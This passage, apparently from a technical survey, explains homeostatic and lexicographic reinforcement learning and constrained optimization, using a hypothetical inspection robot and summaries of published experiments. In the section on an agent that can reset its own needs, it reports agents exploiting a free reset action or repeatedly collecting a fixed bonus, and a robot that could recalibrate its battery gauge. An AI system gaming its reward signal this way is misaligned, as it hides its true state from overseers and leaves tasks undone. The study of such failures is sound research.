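Dulberg and colleagues tested the two designs in a simulated grid world. Each of the agent's four internal variables depended on a different resource, and each resource was concentrated around its own spot. At every step the agent moved to a neighboring cell and absorbed whatever resources were there, while each variable fell by 0.004. All four variables started at 0.5 and had a set point of 5. If the agent stayed at one rich spot, the other three variables kept falling. The agent had a single life of 30,000 steps, so it had to learn while its variables were falling.

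One version of the agent used a single neural network and received the fall in the merged drive as its reward. The other used four smaller networks, each rewarded only for the fall in the drive for its own variable. Each small network estimated the long-run value of every move for its variable, and the agent chose the move with the highest total across the four estimates. Both versions had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, and every network received the nearby resources and all four internal variables as input. The researchers used the discount that worked best for the single network in both versions, so this choice did not favor the four-network version.

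Learning agents usually have to try random actions at first, or they may settle on a mediocre routine before finding a better one. Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this exploration period from a single step to 10,000 steps. The single learner performed better with longer periods, up to a point that the researchers had to find by tuning. The length made little difference to how well the four learners performed. Even with almost no random exploration, they matched or beat the best single learners.

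This is probably because the four learners favor different actions. When an inspection robot's battery learner wins and the robot drives to the charger, the joint learner receives data about the charger and everything along the way. It may learn that the floor there is smoother, which it would not have discovered if it had controlled the robot alone.

In another test, the researchers fixed the fourth variable at 20 from step 15,000 onward. Neither version of the agent had encountered that value, and nothing the agent did could change it. The four learners kept the other three variables near their set points, but the single learner lost control of them and showed no clear recovery in the remaining 15,000 steps.

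This looks like a strong result for separate learners, but the drive function can explain much of it. The merged drive had n = 4 and m = 2, so a large deviation on one variable suppresses the reward for improving the others. Suppose another variable is one unit below its set point and the agent corrects it. If the fourth variable is at its set point too, the merged reward is 1. If it is stuck at 20, which is 15 units too high, the reward for the same correction is

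√(15⁴ + 1⁴) − √(15⁴) ≈ 0.002

The single learner thus lost nearly all its incentive to correct the other three variables. With separate rewards, the same correction still earned 1. A broken scanner that holds the person alarm at 0.9 causes the same problem by making charging seem unimportant. If the merged drive had used m = 1, the stuck variable would have canceled out of the reward.

More generally, the two versions had different goals. With these exponents, each separate drive is a squared deviation, so the four learners together minimize a sum of squares, while the single learner minimizes the square root of a sum of fourth powers. A cleaner experiment would reward the single learner with the sum of the four separate rewards, so that only the number of learners differed.

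The group's larger study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), repeated the comparison in various simulated environments. Agents with a separate learner for each need again explored without being forced to, and they coped better when the environment changed. They also still maintained their variables well as the number of needs increased. The group attributes the last two advantages to better exploration and more efficient internal representations. This is plausible because a learner that handles one need can ignore features of the environment that matter only to the others.

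Yoshida and colleagues cite this study as a sign that separate learners are more efficient in complex environments, but no independent team appears to have replicated the study. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) discusses the design but trains only one agent, on two resources, and does not compare it with separate learners. The advantage is therefore plausible for simulated agents with many needs, but there is little evidence yet that it carries over to real robots.

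### Separate learners still have to agree

In the experiments by Dulberg and colleagues, adding the action values sets the exchange rate between needs, so one need can still compensate for another even though their rewards are separate. Suppose the inspection robot is in state C, with a person nearby. The battery learner values driving to the charger at 5, the person learner values it at −4, and both value stopping at 0. Driving totals 1 and stopping totals 0, so the robot drives toward the person.

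As in reward decomposition, the learners' values add up correctly only if they all describe the same policy. If they do, the four learners eventually make the same trade-offs as a single learner trained on the sum of their rewards. Separate learners may reach that result faster, but a designer who dislikes the trade-offs has to change how the agent combines the values. Dulberg and colleagues suggest training another learner to adjust the weight of each need as circumstances change.

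The condition that all values describe the same policy is easy to violate. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) studied agents in which a central arbitrator adds up the values from several learners and picks the action with the highest total. They found that the learning method determines whether the agent as a whole behaves well.

*Q-learning*, a common method, updates the value of an action using the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. But when each learner applies this rule separately, it uses the next action that is best for its own need. It therefore values the current action as if it alone will control the robot from the next step onward.

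Suppose the inspection robot is between a charger and a repair dock at the end of a shift. It will stay all night in whichever one it enters. Charging is worth 1 to the battery learner, repair is worth 1 to the joint learner, and γ is 0.9.

| Action | Battery learner | Joint learner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the charger | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Enter the repair dock | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait one step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

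The battery learner values waiting at 0.9, assuming the robot will enter the charger next. The joint learner also values waiting at 0.9, assuming the robot will enter the repair dock next. The robot can't enter both at once, but the total of 1.8 makes waiting look best. The same calculation applies at the next step, so the robot waits all night without being charged or repaired.

As a remedy, Russell and Zimdars propose training each learner with *Sarsa*, which uses the value of the next action the robot actually takes. If the robot goes to the charger after waiting, the joint learner's value for waiting falls to 0. The total for waiting is then 0.9, so the robot enters a dock at once. Russell and Zimdars showed that learners trained this way lead to the best policy for the sum of the rewards, while learners trained separately with Q-learning do not.

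Dulberg and colleagues used separate Q-learning, yet their agent did well. One reason may be that meeting one need rarely kept the agent from meeting the others, since it could visit the other resources later. Another may be that they used a discount of 0.5, which limits how much each learner can overestimate future rewards. With that discount, waiting in the example of the two docks would be worth 0.5 to each learner, so its total would only tie with the docks. A robot that plans minutes or hours ahead needs a discount much closer to 1, so Sarsa's correction would matter more. But Sarsa learns from what the current policy does, which makes it harder to reuse old experience as Dulberg and colleagues' networks did.

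### An agent that can reset its own needs

A homeostatic reward also depends on the agent having no shortcut for changing its internal readings. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested what happens when the agent has one. In one simulated task, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In another, it has to use a key to get to a ball behind a locked door. Reaching the goal quickly earns a task reward of nearly 1.

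Metoyer added three artificial needs: to see something new, to pick something up and to open a door. Each need started at 0.5 and grew at every step until the agent relieved it. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, and any fall in drive counted as extra reward. The agent could observe all three needs directly. In some runs, it could also use a free action that reset all of them to 0.

The agents learned the door task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action and in 2 of 80 with it. They learned the ball task in 20 of 20 runs without it and in 0 of 20 with it.

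The cancellation in Keramati and Gutkin's proof means the agents can't collect endless reward. Every time a need grows back, the agent receives a penalty equal to the relief it can get by removing the need again. However often the agent presses reset, its net relief can't exceed the drive at the start, which is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

Solving the task earned more reward than never reaching the goal. An agent can press reset at the start and still go on to the goal. Metoyer calculated the rewards for 200 layouts of each task. After discounting, the best solutions earned at least 1.46 in the door task and 1.56 in the ball task, with only one or two presses of reset. An agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75. Even so, the learning algorithm failed to find a way to solve the task.

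The agents' behavior fits this explanation. The reset action made up 6% to 27% of their steps in the door task, compared with 14% for an agent that chooses among its seven actions at random, so they had not become fixated on it. Overall, their choices remained close to random. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. Nearly all had reached the goal by chance early in training, but few had begun to learn how to reach it again.

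Metoyer suggests that the reset made almost any behavior good enough. An agent that acts at random presses reset often enough to keep its needs low, so it already collects most of the 0.75. The rare reward for reaching the goal then competes with frequent small reliefs. The study did not test this explanation directly, but it did test what happens when each press is penalized. All the runs in the table use the door task and the same training settings.

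| Training signal | Cost per press | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | No reset action | 11 of 20 |
| Task reward and needs | No reset action | 20 of 20 |
| Task reward and needs | 0 | 1 of 20 |
| Task reward and needs | 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| Task reward and needs | 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| Task reward and needs | 1 | 20 of 20 |

The needs helped the agents learn when they could not reset them, but when they could reset them without a penalty, the same needs hurt learning. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, the agents learned the task in every run, though more slowly than without the reset. The number of presses may explain why the threshold lies between 0.01 and 0.1. A random agent presses reset about 91 times in a full episode. At 0.01 per press, it loses 0.91, and an agent can stay ahead by pressing somewhat less often. At 0.1, it loses 9.1, far more than the 0.75 it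 can gain. Metoyer had expected agents to keep pressing at 0.1 and published that failed prediction along with eight others.

Some agents also went wrong without a reset action. When needs grew quickly in the door task, many agents learned to pick up and drop the key repeatedly. This kept the need to pick things up low, while the other two needs stayed at or near their maximum. The agents' total relief was between −1.54 and −1.27, so the merged reward did not favor this behavior. An agent can therefore neglect two of its three needs even when the merging rule penalizes it for doing so. The behavior depended on the training settings and did not persist in the ball task.

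A fixed bonus was easier to exploit. When Metoyer replaced the needs with a constant bonus for each event, agents in all 20 runs collected it repeatedly. They picked up the key about 297 times per episode and earned a total bonus of about 77, roughly 100 times the most that the needs could provide. A charging bonus for a robot would have the same weakness, because the robot could earn it again by draining and recharging its battery.

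A real robot might have a similar reset if its software could recalibrate the battery gauge or clear a fault code. The consequences would be worse than in the simulation, because the battery would still be empty while the gauge showed full. Denying the learning agent access to such commands would be safer than penalizing their use, since the right penalty depends on the task and the training method. Metoyer tested only two small tasks and one learning algorithm.

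The study did not compare merged signals with separate ones. Separate learners might not have avoided the problem, because the reset lowered all three needs and would have rewarded each learner. The drive was also a sum of squares, so the merged reward equaled the sum of the three separate rewards. Disagreement among three learners might still have caused enough exploration to reach the goal, as in Dulberg and colleagues' grid world, but testing this would require a new experiment.

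## Does a strict order of priority avoid bad trades?

All the methods so far let a large enough gain on one alarm make up for a loss on another. A strict order of priority rules this out. If the safety of people comes first, no amount of battery charge can justify even a slightly higher risk of injury. But the robot must then also give up any amount of charge for the smallest gain in safety. Designers can soften the order by treating small differences in safety as ties, but then a gain in charge can again outweigh a small loss in safety.

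### Choosing by one priority at a time

A *lexicographic ordering* works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. Suppose the inspection robot puts the safety of people first, its own survival second and its work third. It has five possible plans:

| Plan | Chance of injury | Chance of losing the robot | Machines inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
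| Continue | 0.0001 | 0.216 | 5 |
| Drive to the charger through the busy hall | 0.001 | 0.109 | 0 |
| Take an empty detour to the charger | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Take the detour and inspect on the way | 0 | 0.15 | 2 |
| Stop | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

The robot first compares the plans by chance of injury. The lowest is 0, so it discards continuing and the busy hall. Among the other three plans, the lowest chance of losing the robot is 0.15, so it discards stopping. The two detours are still tied, so the robot compares them by number of machines and chooses to inspect on the way.

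The designer had to choose an order but no weights. The scales don't matter either, because the robot never compares numbers from different columns. Squaring one column and taking the square root of another would change nothing here, but it could change even a score that takes the maximum across columns.

A lexicographic ordering can also separate states A and C, which tie under every merging rule that treats the alarms alike. If the person alarm comes first, state C is the most urgent. But state B ranks second, because its person alarm is 0.3 and state A's is only 0.1. The robot in state B needs routine maintenance, while the one in state A is 25 minutes from its battery limit. State A's battery alarm of 0.9 doesn't affect the ranking.

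The same thing can happen with plans. If a locked door blocks the detour, stopping is the only plan left with no chance of injury. The robot therefore accepts a 60% chance of being lost to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of hurting someone. Some owners would agree with that choice, but the robot would still stop if the chance of injury were one in a billion.

### Hausner's theorem and "Safety First"

An owner who would accept no chance of injury to save a robot violates continuity but can still satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem covers such preferences. As Shakerinava and colleagues state it, a person's preferences satisfy these three axioms if and only if an ordered list of utilities represents them. The person compares options by the expected value of the first utility and uses each later one only to break ties in those before it. If one utility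 is enough, the preferences also satisfy continuity, and the result is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

More than one list of utilities can describe the same choices. Adding any multiple of the first utility to the second doesn't change any choice, because the second matters only when options tie on the first. So nobody could infer an exchange rate between the two from the person's choices.

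Hausner's theorem also leaves open how many entries the list needs. Shakerinava and colleagues identify a simple case that needs exactly two. Under their *Safety First* axiom, any chance of one particular outcome, such as an injury, is worse than every safe option. If continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, every option can be ranked by its probability of safety and its expected utility given safety. The person compares the probabilities first, and the utilities only if the probabilities are equal.

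Suppose a plan has a 1% chance of injuring someone. If nobody is hurt, it has a 75% chance of a full inspection worth 10 and a 25% chance of a partial inspection worth 6, so its expected utility given safety is 9. Under a strict order of priority, a plan with a 99.1% chance of safety ranks above this one, which has a 99% chance, even if the robot inspects nothing.

Shakerinava and colleagues extend the result to decisions made over many steps. In one of their examples, the agent has four steps, and leaving certain states carries a 10% chance of disaster. From one starting state, it gives up a high reward because the other direction is safer. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it takes the one with more reward. In general, the second utility of a run that continues safely past its current step is

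v = pr + γv′

where r is the reward for the current step, p is the probability that the rest of the run stays safe, γ is the discount for that step, and v′ is the second utility of the rest. A reward therefore counts for less if an accident is likely to follow it.

They also prove that a lexicographic agent never needs to choose at random, and that a single policy is best from every starting state. The proof assumes that the agent discounts every priority, but the Safety First utility does not discount the probability of safety. The proof therefore doesn't directly cover that utility for runs with no fixed end. If a designer adds a discount to satisfy the proof, an injury tomorrow counts for less than an injury today.

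### Imitating a priority with a large weight

No single score can represent the full lexicographic order when both safety and task value can vary continuously. Suppose such a score existed. At every probability of safety, an option with a task value of 1 would have to score higher than one with a task value of 0, and the gap between the two scores would contain a fraction of whole numbers. The gaps for different probabilities couldn't overlap, because the safer option must always score higher. Each probability would therefore need its own fraction, but there are more probabilities between 0 and 1 than fractions.

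A robot that chooses among finitely many options doesn't face this problem. It can use the score

U = W × (probability of safety) + task value

which gives the lexicographic order if W is large enough. In the worst case, the safer option has the lowest possible task value and is safer by only the smallest gap that occurs. Its safety advantage must still outweigh the whole range of task values, so W must exceed that range divided by the smallest gap. With a range of 1 and a gap of 0.000001, W must exceed one million. With three priorities on the same scales, the highest weight must exceed about one trillion.

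A weight smaller than the formula's safe minimum is sometimes enough to produce the lexicographic choice. In the earlier choice between continuing, driving to the charger and stopping, the lexicographic choice was to stop. The formula would have given a safe minimum of 4,910, but the robot stopped whenever one injury counted as much as 3,840 or more lost robots.

Such large weights magnify estimation errors. With W at one million, an error of 0.00001 in the probability of safety moves the score by 10, which is ten times the range of task values. A strict order has the same weakness, since any error in the first priority can determine the choice. But combining the two quantities into one large score also causes a rounding problem. The 32-bit numbers common in machine learning can't represent steps smaller than about 0.06 near one million, so smaller differences in task value are lost. Storing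 the two quantities separately avoids the rounding problem.

Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a single reward may be enough for a specific task in a known, fixed environment. The case for an explicit order is stronger when the designer can't know the smallest gap in advance, for instance because the robot will work in many different plants.

### When the smallest difference decides

Estimates of risk are rarely exactly equal, even when the risks are. Suppose two routes each carry a 1 in 100,000 chance of injury, and the designer estimates both risks from a million simulated trips on each route. Each route should produce about 10 injuries, but one might produce 8 and the other 13. The two counts match in only about 9% of such comparisons. In the rest, the choice of route depends on chance, and the charge each route uses has no effect.

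A strict order can even create danger if it uses only the alarms' current levels. Suppose the inspection robot is in state A next to a fire exit, and it stops whenever the person alarm is above 0. People keep walking by 3.3 meters away. They raise the person alarm only to 0.1, but this outranks a battery alarm of 0.9, so the robot doesn't move. Its battery reaches the 15% limit after 25 minutes and is empty after about 70. The robot then blocks the exit until someone moves it.

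A defender of strict priorities could reply that the order was right but the robot measured the wrong thing. The first priority should have been the chance that anyone gets hurt during the whole shift, rather than the current distance to the nearest person. Suppose driving past the people to the charger carries a 0.0001 chance of injury, while blocking the exit carries a 0.0003 chance because a fire might break out. A robot that ranks plans by the risk over the whole shift would drive to the charger.

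This reply works if the robot has a good forecast, but the designer has to estimate how often fires happen and how much a blocked exit matters. If that estimate is too low by more than a factor of three, the robot stays where it is. A learning agent must also give enough weight to the distant future. A harm 70 minutes away has a weight of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ with a discount factor of 0.99 per second, compared with about 0.66 with a factor of 0.9999.

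A longer horizon also makes ties rarer, because over a whole shift nearly everything the robot does changes someone's risk a little. Inspecting one more machine might reveal a dangerous fault, or it might put the robot in someone's way. The robot may therefore never reach its second priority. A better forecast of injuries also gives lower priorities no more weight, so the robot would still risk its own loss to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of hurting someone.

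### Thresholds and slack

Researchers have softened strict orders in two main ways. *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) takes the first approach, giving each priority except the last a *threshold*, a fixed level that counts as good enough. The agent treats all values beyond the threshold as equal and moves on to the next priority.

The other approach is slack, which treats options as tied if they are close enough to the best one available. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) illustrates the difference with a journey. A threshold requires arrival within 30 minutes, while slack allows any trip at most 20% slower than the fastest possible one.

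Suppose the detour is closed and the inspection robot has a threshold of 0.0005 for the chance of injury. Continuing and stopping both meet the threshold, but going through the busy hall does not. The robot continues because that has a lower chance of losing the robot than stopping does, 0.216 against 0.60. Allowing a slack of 0.0005 above the lowest available chance of injury gives the same result, because the safest plan has no chance of injury.

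The two approaches give different results in a crowded plant where even the safest plan carries a 0.002 chance of injury. No plan meets the threshold, so the robot goes back to minimizing the chance of injury alone. With slack, it would consider any plan with a chance of injury up to 0.0025. The designer has to know what the robot can achieve to set a useful threshold. Slack doesn't require that knowledge, but it allows some extra risk even where the robot could avoid all of it.

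Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, introduced slack for planning over many steps because they found a strict order too rigid. A strict order would reject a large saving in cost to avoid a minimal risk. They also let the order depend on the situation. In their example, a car can drive itself on some roads. If the driver is tired, the planner puts those roads first and allows no slack. If the driver is alert, it puts travel time first, perhaps with some slack so that it can use more self-driving roads. The inspection robot could similarly put people first in the hall and its battery first in an empty tunnel.

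Small concessions add up over many steps. If the agent gives up η at every step, the total with discount factor γ is η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ). To keep this total within a slack of δ, Wray and colleagues allow only η = (1 − γ)δ per step. With δ at 0.05 and γ at 0.99, the agent may give up 0.0005 at each step.

This limit protects the first priority, but it can be far too strict. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein point out in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* that policies found with per-step limits can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. An agent might do better to use all its slack on one valuable detour than to spread it over every step. Their method applies the slack to the whole run. It finds the lowest total for the first cost, then minimizes the second cost while letting the first exceed that total by no more than the slack, and so on down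 the list.

When the slack applies to the whole run, however, the best policy may have to choose at random. In an example by Miura and colleagues, one path has a first cost of 0 and a second cost of 1, and the other path has the reverse. With a slack of 0.3 on the first cost, the best policy takes the second path 30% of the time, which lowers the average second cost to 0.7. An agent that can't randomize must always take the first path, at a second cost of 1. If the first cost were an injury, the random policy would stay within the slack on average, but about 30% of trips would end in the injury.

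Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein applied slack to the problem of unwanted side effects, which agents can cause when their model of the world leaves something out. Their agent learns a penalty for side effects from feedback, and a lexicographic planner with slack takes the penalty into account. This reduced side effects in tests in three settings.

### How slack can send a choice in a circle

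Slack can cause trouble if the robot compares options in pairs. Suppose it has three plans and treats differences in risk of up to 0.05 as ties.

| Plan | Risk | Task value |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 1 |
| Moderate | 0.04 | 2 |
| Bold | 0.08 | 3 |

The moderate plan beats the cautious one because their risks count as tied and the moderate plan has the higher task value. The bold plan beats the moderate one for the same reason. But the cautious plan beats the bold one because their risks differ by 0.08, which is too much to ignore. A robot that keeps comparing its current plan with the next alternative could switch plans forever.

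The psychologist Amos Tversky found similar cycles in people in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Some of his participants ignored small differences in the chance of winning and chose the gamble with the larger prize. When the difference was large, they chose the gamble more likely to pay out. These preferences violate transitivity, so neither a single utility nor Hausner's list can represent them.

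Most algorithms avoid the cycle by filtering all the options together. They find the lowest risk in the whole set, which is 0, and discard every plan more than 0.05 above it. This removes the bold plan, and the robot chooses the moderate plan because it has the higher task value of the remaining two.

Filtering always produces an answer, but the answer can depend on plans the robot doesn't choose. If the cautious plan becomes unavailable, the lowest risk rises to 0.04 and the bold plan passes the filter. The robot then switches from moderate to bold and doubles its risk, although neither plan has changed. A fixed threshold of 0.05 avoids this because it excludes the bold plan whatever else is available.

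### Learning a policy with priorities

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) turned this filter into a learning algorithm. The agent estimates each action's long-run value separately for each priority. It keeps the actions whose value for the first priority is within a small tolerance of the best, filters those by the second priority, and continues down the list. Skalse and colleagues describe the 1998 algorithm by Gábor and colleagues as a special case with a tolerance of zero.

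The agent applies the same filter during learning. When it updates the battery value of an action, it considers only the next actions that the person priority would allow. This avoids the error that Russell and Zimdars found in separate Q-learning.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent eventually learns a lexicographically optimal policy if the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions. Designers generally can't know this difference in advance. For other tolerances, the paper proves that the loss in the first priority is at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ. With a tolerance of 0.01 and γ at 0.99, this limit is 1, which guarantees nothing if the first priority is a probability of safety. The actual loss may be much smaller.

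They tested several versions of their method against algorithms that maximize reward within a safety limit. In a pole-balancing task with a restricted area for the cart, the version based on action values earned the most reward of all the agents that learned to be safe. In a large grid with dangerous squares, where a random push moved the agent 10% of the time, the same version was the safest but earned no reward. This fits the worry about strict orders, since an agent that never goes near the goal can avoid most of the danger. Two other versions, which adjust the policy directly, were less safe but earned the most reward.

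The third task was a busy road intersection. None of the algorithms reduced collisions much below a random agent's level, but they still learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, because the agent improves its second priority when it can't improve the first. For a real car, that would be a poor outcome, because a designer would want a car that can't avoid collisions to stay out of the intersection. The algorithms also aim only for a safe final policy and don't guarantee safety during training.

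Thresholds have a different problem. Tercan and Prabhu studied a maze in which the first priority is to reach a goal and the second is to avoid bad tiles. The agent earns a reward only at the goal, and the threshold equals that reward. With discounting, an action three steps from the goal is worth less than the full reward and misses the threshold, so the agent ignores the bad tiles until its last step. Without discounting, every action meets the threshold because the agent could still reach the goal later. The agent then has no reason ever to go there. Using the same slack in every state doesn't solve this problem either.

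Their alternative, the Lexicographic Projection Algorithm (LPA), adjusts the policy directly, searching for a change that improves the first unmet priority without harming those already met. On this kind of maze, 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. In another maze, where avoiding bad tiles was the top priority, 7 of 10 did. LPA thus solved problems on which the threshold method failed, but not reliably.

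### LexiSafe and learning from recorded data

A robot can't safely learn about injuries by trial and error, so some methods use only recorded data. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy on such data in two alternating phases. The first makes actions with fewer safety violations more likely, and the second makes high-reward actions more likely. To keep the second phase from undoing the first, LexiSafe subtracts a weighted penalty for safety violations from the reward and raises the weight whenever estimated violations exceed a set limit. LexiSafe is therefore closer to a threshold with an adjustable weight than to a strict order of priority.

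Yang and colleagues compared it with five other methods on 12 simulated tasks, such as running at a limited speed or driving in a circle. BC-Safe imitates only the safe recordings, and FISOR treats safety as a hard limit. LSPC-O, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, trains separate models for safety and performance. CPQ penalizes actions unlike those in the data, and COptiDICE corrects for differences between the recorded behavior and the new policy. The table shows each method's average results across all the tasks. A cost below 1 is within the safety limit.

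| Method | Tasks within the limit | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 12 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| LSPC-O | 12 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| BC-Safe | 9 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| COptiDICE | 4 | 0.52 | 2.45 |
| FISOR | 12 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| CPQ | 7 | 0.16 | 0.93 |

LexiSafe earned the highest average reward and stayed within the cost limit on every task, but its average cost was nearly three times that of LSPC-O and nine times that of FISOR. If safety had strict priority, FISOR would rank first. LexiSafe ranks first only if all costs below the limit count as equally safe, as Yang and colleagues assume.

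They tested both orders of priority in a driving simulator with two safety costs, one for crashes and one for speed. Whichever cost came first, training brought it within its limit, then did the same for the other, and then raised the reward. They also trained a standard method on the reward minus a weighted sum of the two costs, keeping the speed weight at 1 and trying crash weights from 10 to 5,000. No setting produced a satisfactory policy, and raising the crash weight did not reliably reduce crashes.

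This shows how hard it can be to find good weights by hand. It is weaker evidence for ranking the costs by priority, because LexiSafe also adjusts its weights automatically during training. A weighted sum with the same automatic adjustment would have been a fairer comparison. The test also covered only one driving environment.

LexiSafe mathematically guarantees that, with enough data, the cost will exceed the limit by at most a small amount. The amount of data required grows with the fourth power of the planning horizon, so looking twice as far ahead can take 16 times as much data. The guarantee also assumes that the recordings cover the situations the new policy will meet, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge may be hard to check in practice.

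### LPPG-RL and conflicting improvements

*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for agents whose actions vary continuously, such as the torque at a joint. For each priority, the method computes the *gradient*, the direction of change in the neural network policy's parameters that improves that priority fastest. It then removes any part of the lowest priority's gradient that would harm a higher priority.

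For example, suppose a policy has two parameters. The person priority improves fastest in the direction (1, 0), and the battery priority in the direction (−1, 1). Following the battery direction would lower the first parameter, which would harm the person priority. The closest harmless direction is (0, 1), so the method raises only the second parameter. If no useful direction remains, it drops the lowest priority for that update and tries again.

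At each update, the method also picks a random number of top priorities and ignores the rest. Without this step, the agent may spend most of its time near a low-priority goal and learn too little about the others.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on a small map with an obstacle and one or two goals. They compared it with LPA and with Lexicographic PPO (LPPO), one of the methods that Skalse and colleagues introduced. The table shows the results with two goals, averaged over 10 training runs. Higher numbers are better, and "failed" means that Qiu and colleagues did not count the task as completed.

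| Method | Stay on the map | Avoid the obstacle | First goal | Second goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | 98 | 0 | 631 | 246 (failed) |
| LPPO | 100 | −10 (failed) | 753 | 382 (failed) |
| LPPG-RL without random selection | 98 | 0 | 199 (failed) | 604 |
| LPPG-RL | 96 | 0 | 587 | 459 |

Only the full version of LPPG-RL completed all four tasks. It also did so when the two goals swapped priority, and it was the only method to avoid the obstacle on the map with one goal. The other methods scored more for the goal on that map because they cut through the obstacle.

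But staying on the map was the first priority, and LPPG-RL scored 96 on it while LPPO scored 100. Under a strict lexicographic comparison, LPPO would win regardless of collisions. Qiu and colleagues attribute the missing points to random exploration and count the task as complete. This is reasonable, but it means they had to allow some shortfall on the first priority to reach a sensible conclusion, even in a test of strict priorities.

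The same thing happened with a simulated humanoid whose priorities were, in order, to stay upright, move forward and save effort. Qiu and colleagues compared LPPG-RL with PPO, a standard learning method, which they trained on the usual weighted sum of the three rewards.

| Measure | Weighted sum | LPPG-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for staying upright | 571 | 543 |
| Reward for moving forward | 62 | 108 |
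| Cost of effort | 27 | 16 |
| Total reward | 620 | 624 |

LPPG-RL moved forward much better and used less effort, but scored slightly lower on its top priority. The difference of 28 is smaller than the variation between the weighted sum's five training runs, so it may be due to chance. Qiu and colleagues suggest that selecting priorities at random leaves less training for staying upright. The totals are too close to show that either method is better overall.

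The extra computation is small for a robot with a few priorities. Finding the adjusted direction took about 0.9 milliseconds with one goal, compared with 18 milliseconds for the fastest general-purpose solver tested. With 100 goals, both took about 3 seconds.

LPPG-RL, like LexiSafe, has so far been tested only in simulation. It keeps the order of priorities fixed, whereas Wray and colleagues let the order depend on the situation.

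## What changes when alarms become constraints?

A designer can set a separate limit for each alarm and let the robot pursue its task within all of them. A fuller battery then can't make up for too much danger to people. But the most common way to train such a robot still merges the task reward and the harms into one weighted score and adjusts the weights automatically during training. Researchers also often add the harms together before setting a limit, so a decrease in one harm can make up for an increase in another.

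### One reward and several budgets

In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the agent receives a reward after each step, as usual, and also one or more *costs*. Each cost measures one kind of harm and has its own *budget*. The agent's task is to

maximize R(π) while keeping C₁(π) ≤ d₁, C₂(π) ≤ d₂, and so on

Here π is the policy, R(π) is its expected total reward, C₁(π) is its expected total for the first cost, and d₁ is the budget for that cost. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

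Suppose the inspection robot is allowed at most a 0.0002 chance of injuring someone and at most a 0.20 chance of being lost. Its reward is the number of machines it inspects.

| Plan | Chance of injury | Chance of losing the robot | Machines inspected | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.0001 | 0.216 | 5 | No |
| Drive to the charger through the busy hall | 0.001 | 0.109 | 0 | No |
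| Take the detour and inspect on the way | 0 | 0.15 | 2 | Yes |
| Stop | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | No |

The robot takes the detour, and the designer never had to say how many machines an injury is worth. But the constraints don't make the robot lower a risk that is already within its limit. If the owner raised the second limit to 0.22, the robot would continue despite a chance of injury that the detour avoids.

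In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constraints as the standard way to describe safety to learning agents. They argue that harms generally have a level below which further reduction doesn't make a system meaningfully safer. This seems right for motor temperature, since a motor well below its limit gains little from running cooler. It is less convincing for injuries, because halving a small risk still halves the number of people hurt.

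Their other arguments are stronger. A cost for hitting a person remains valid whatever job the robot has, while a reward for assembling one product may be useless for the next. They also discuss the objection that designers can get a cost wrong as easily as a reward, so constraints only move the problem. They reply that methods for learning rewards from human feedback can also learn costs, which is true but doesn't help with a harm nobody thought of.

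### Weights that adjust themselves

The most common training method turns the limits into penalties. For two costs, it uses a formula called the *Lagrangian*:

L = R(π) − λ₁(C₁(π) − d₁) − λ₂(C₂(π) − d₂)

The *multipliers* λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that can't go below zero. Training alternates between two steps. The first holds the multipliers fixed and improves the policy. Since the budgets are constants, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λ₁c₁ − λ₂c₂, where r, c₁ and c₂ are the reward and costs of a single step. The second step updates each multiplier:

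new λ₁ = max(0, λ₁ + η(C₁(π) − d₁))

where η sets the size of the change. A multiplier rises while its cost is over budget and falls while its cost is under budget.

Suppose a walking robot has a budget of 0.02 falls and 0.10 overheating events per run. Both multipliers are 1, η is 10, and the current policy averages 0.05 falls and 0.04 overheating events. The multiplier for falls rises to 1.3, and the one for overheating drops to 0.4.

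The agent therefore still learns from a weighted sum, but people set limits instead of weights. An owner can check a limit such as "no more than 2 falls in 100 runs" against the robot's records, but can't check whether 1.3 is the right weight for a fall. Ray and colleagues point out that a designer who chooses a fixed penalty can't tell before training how safe the agent will be. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

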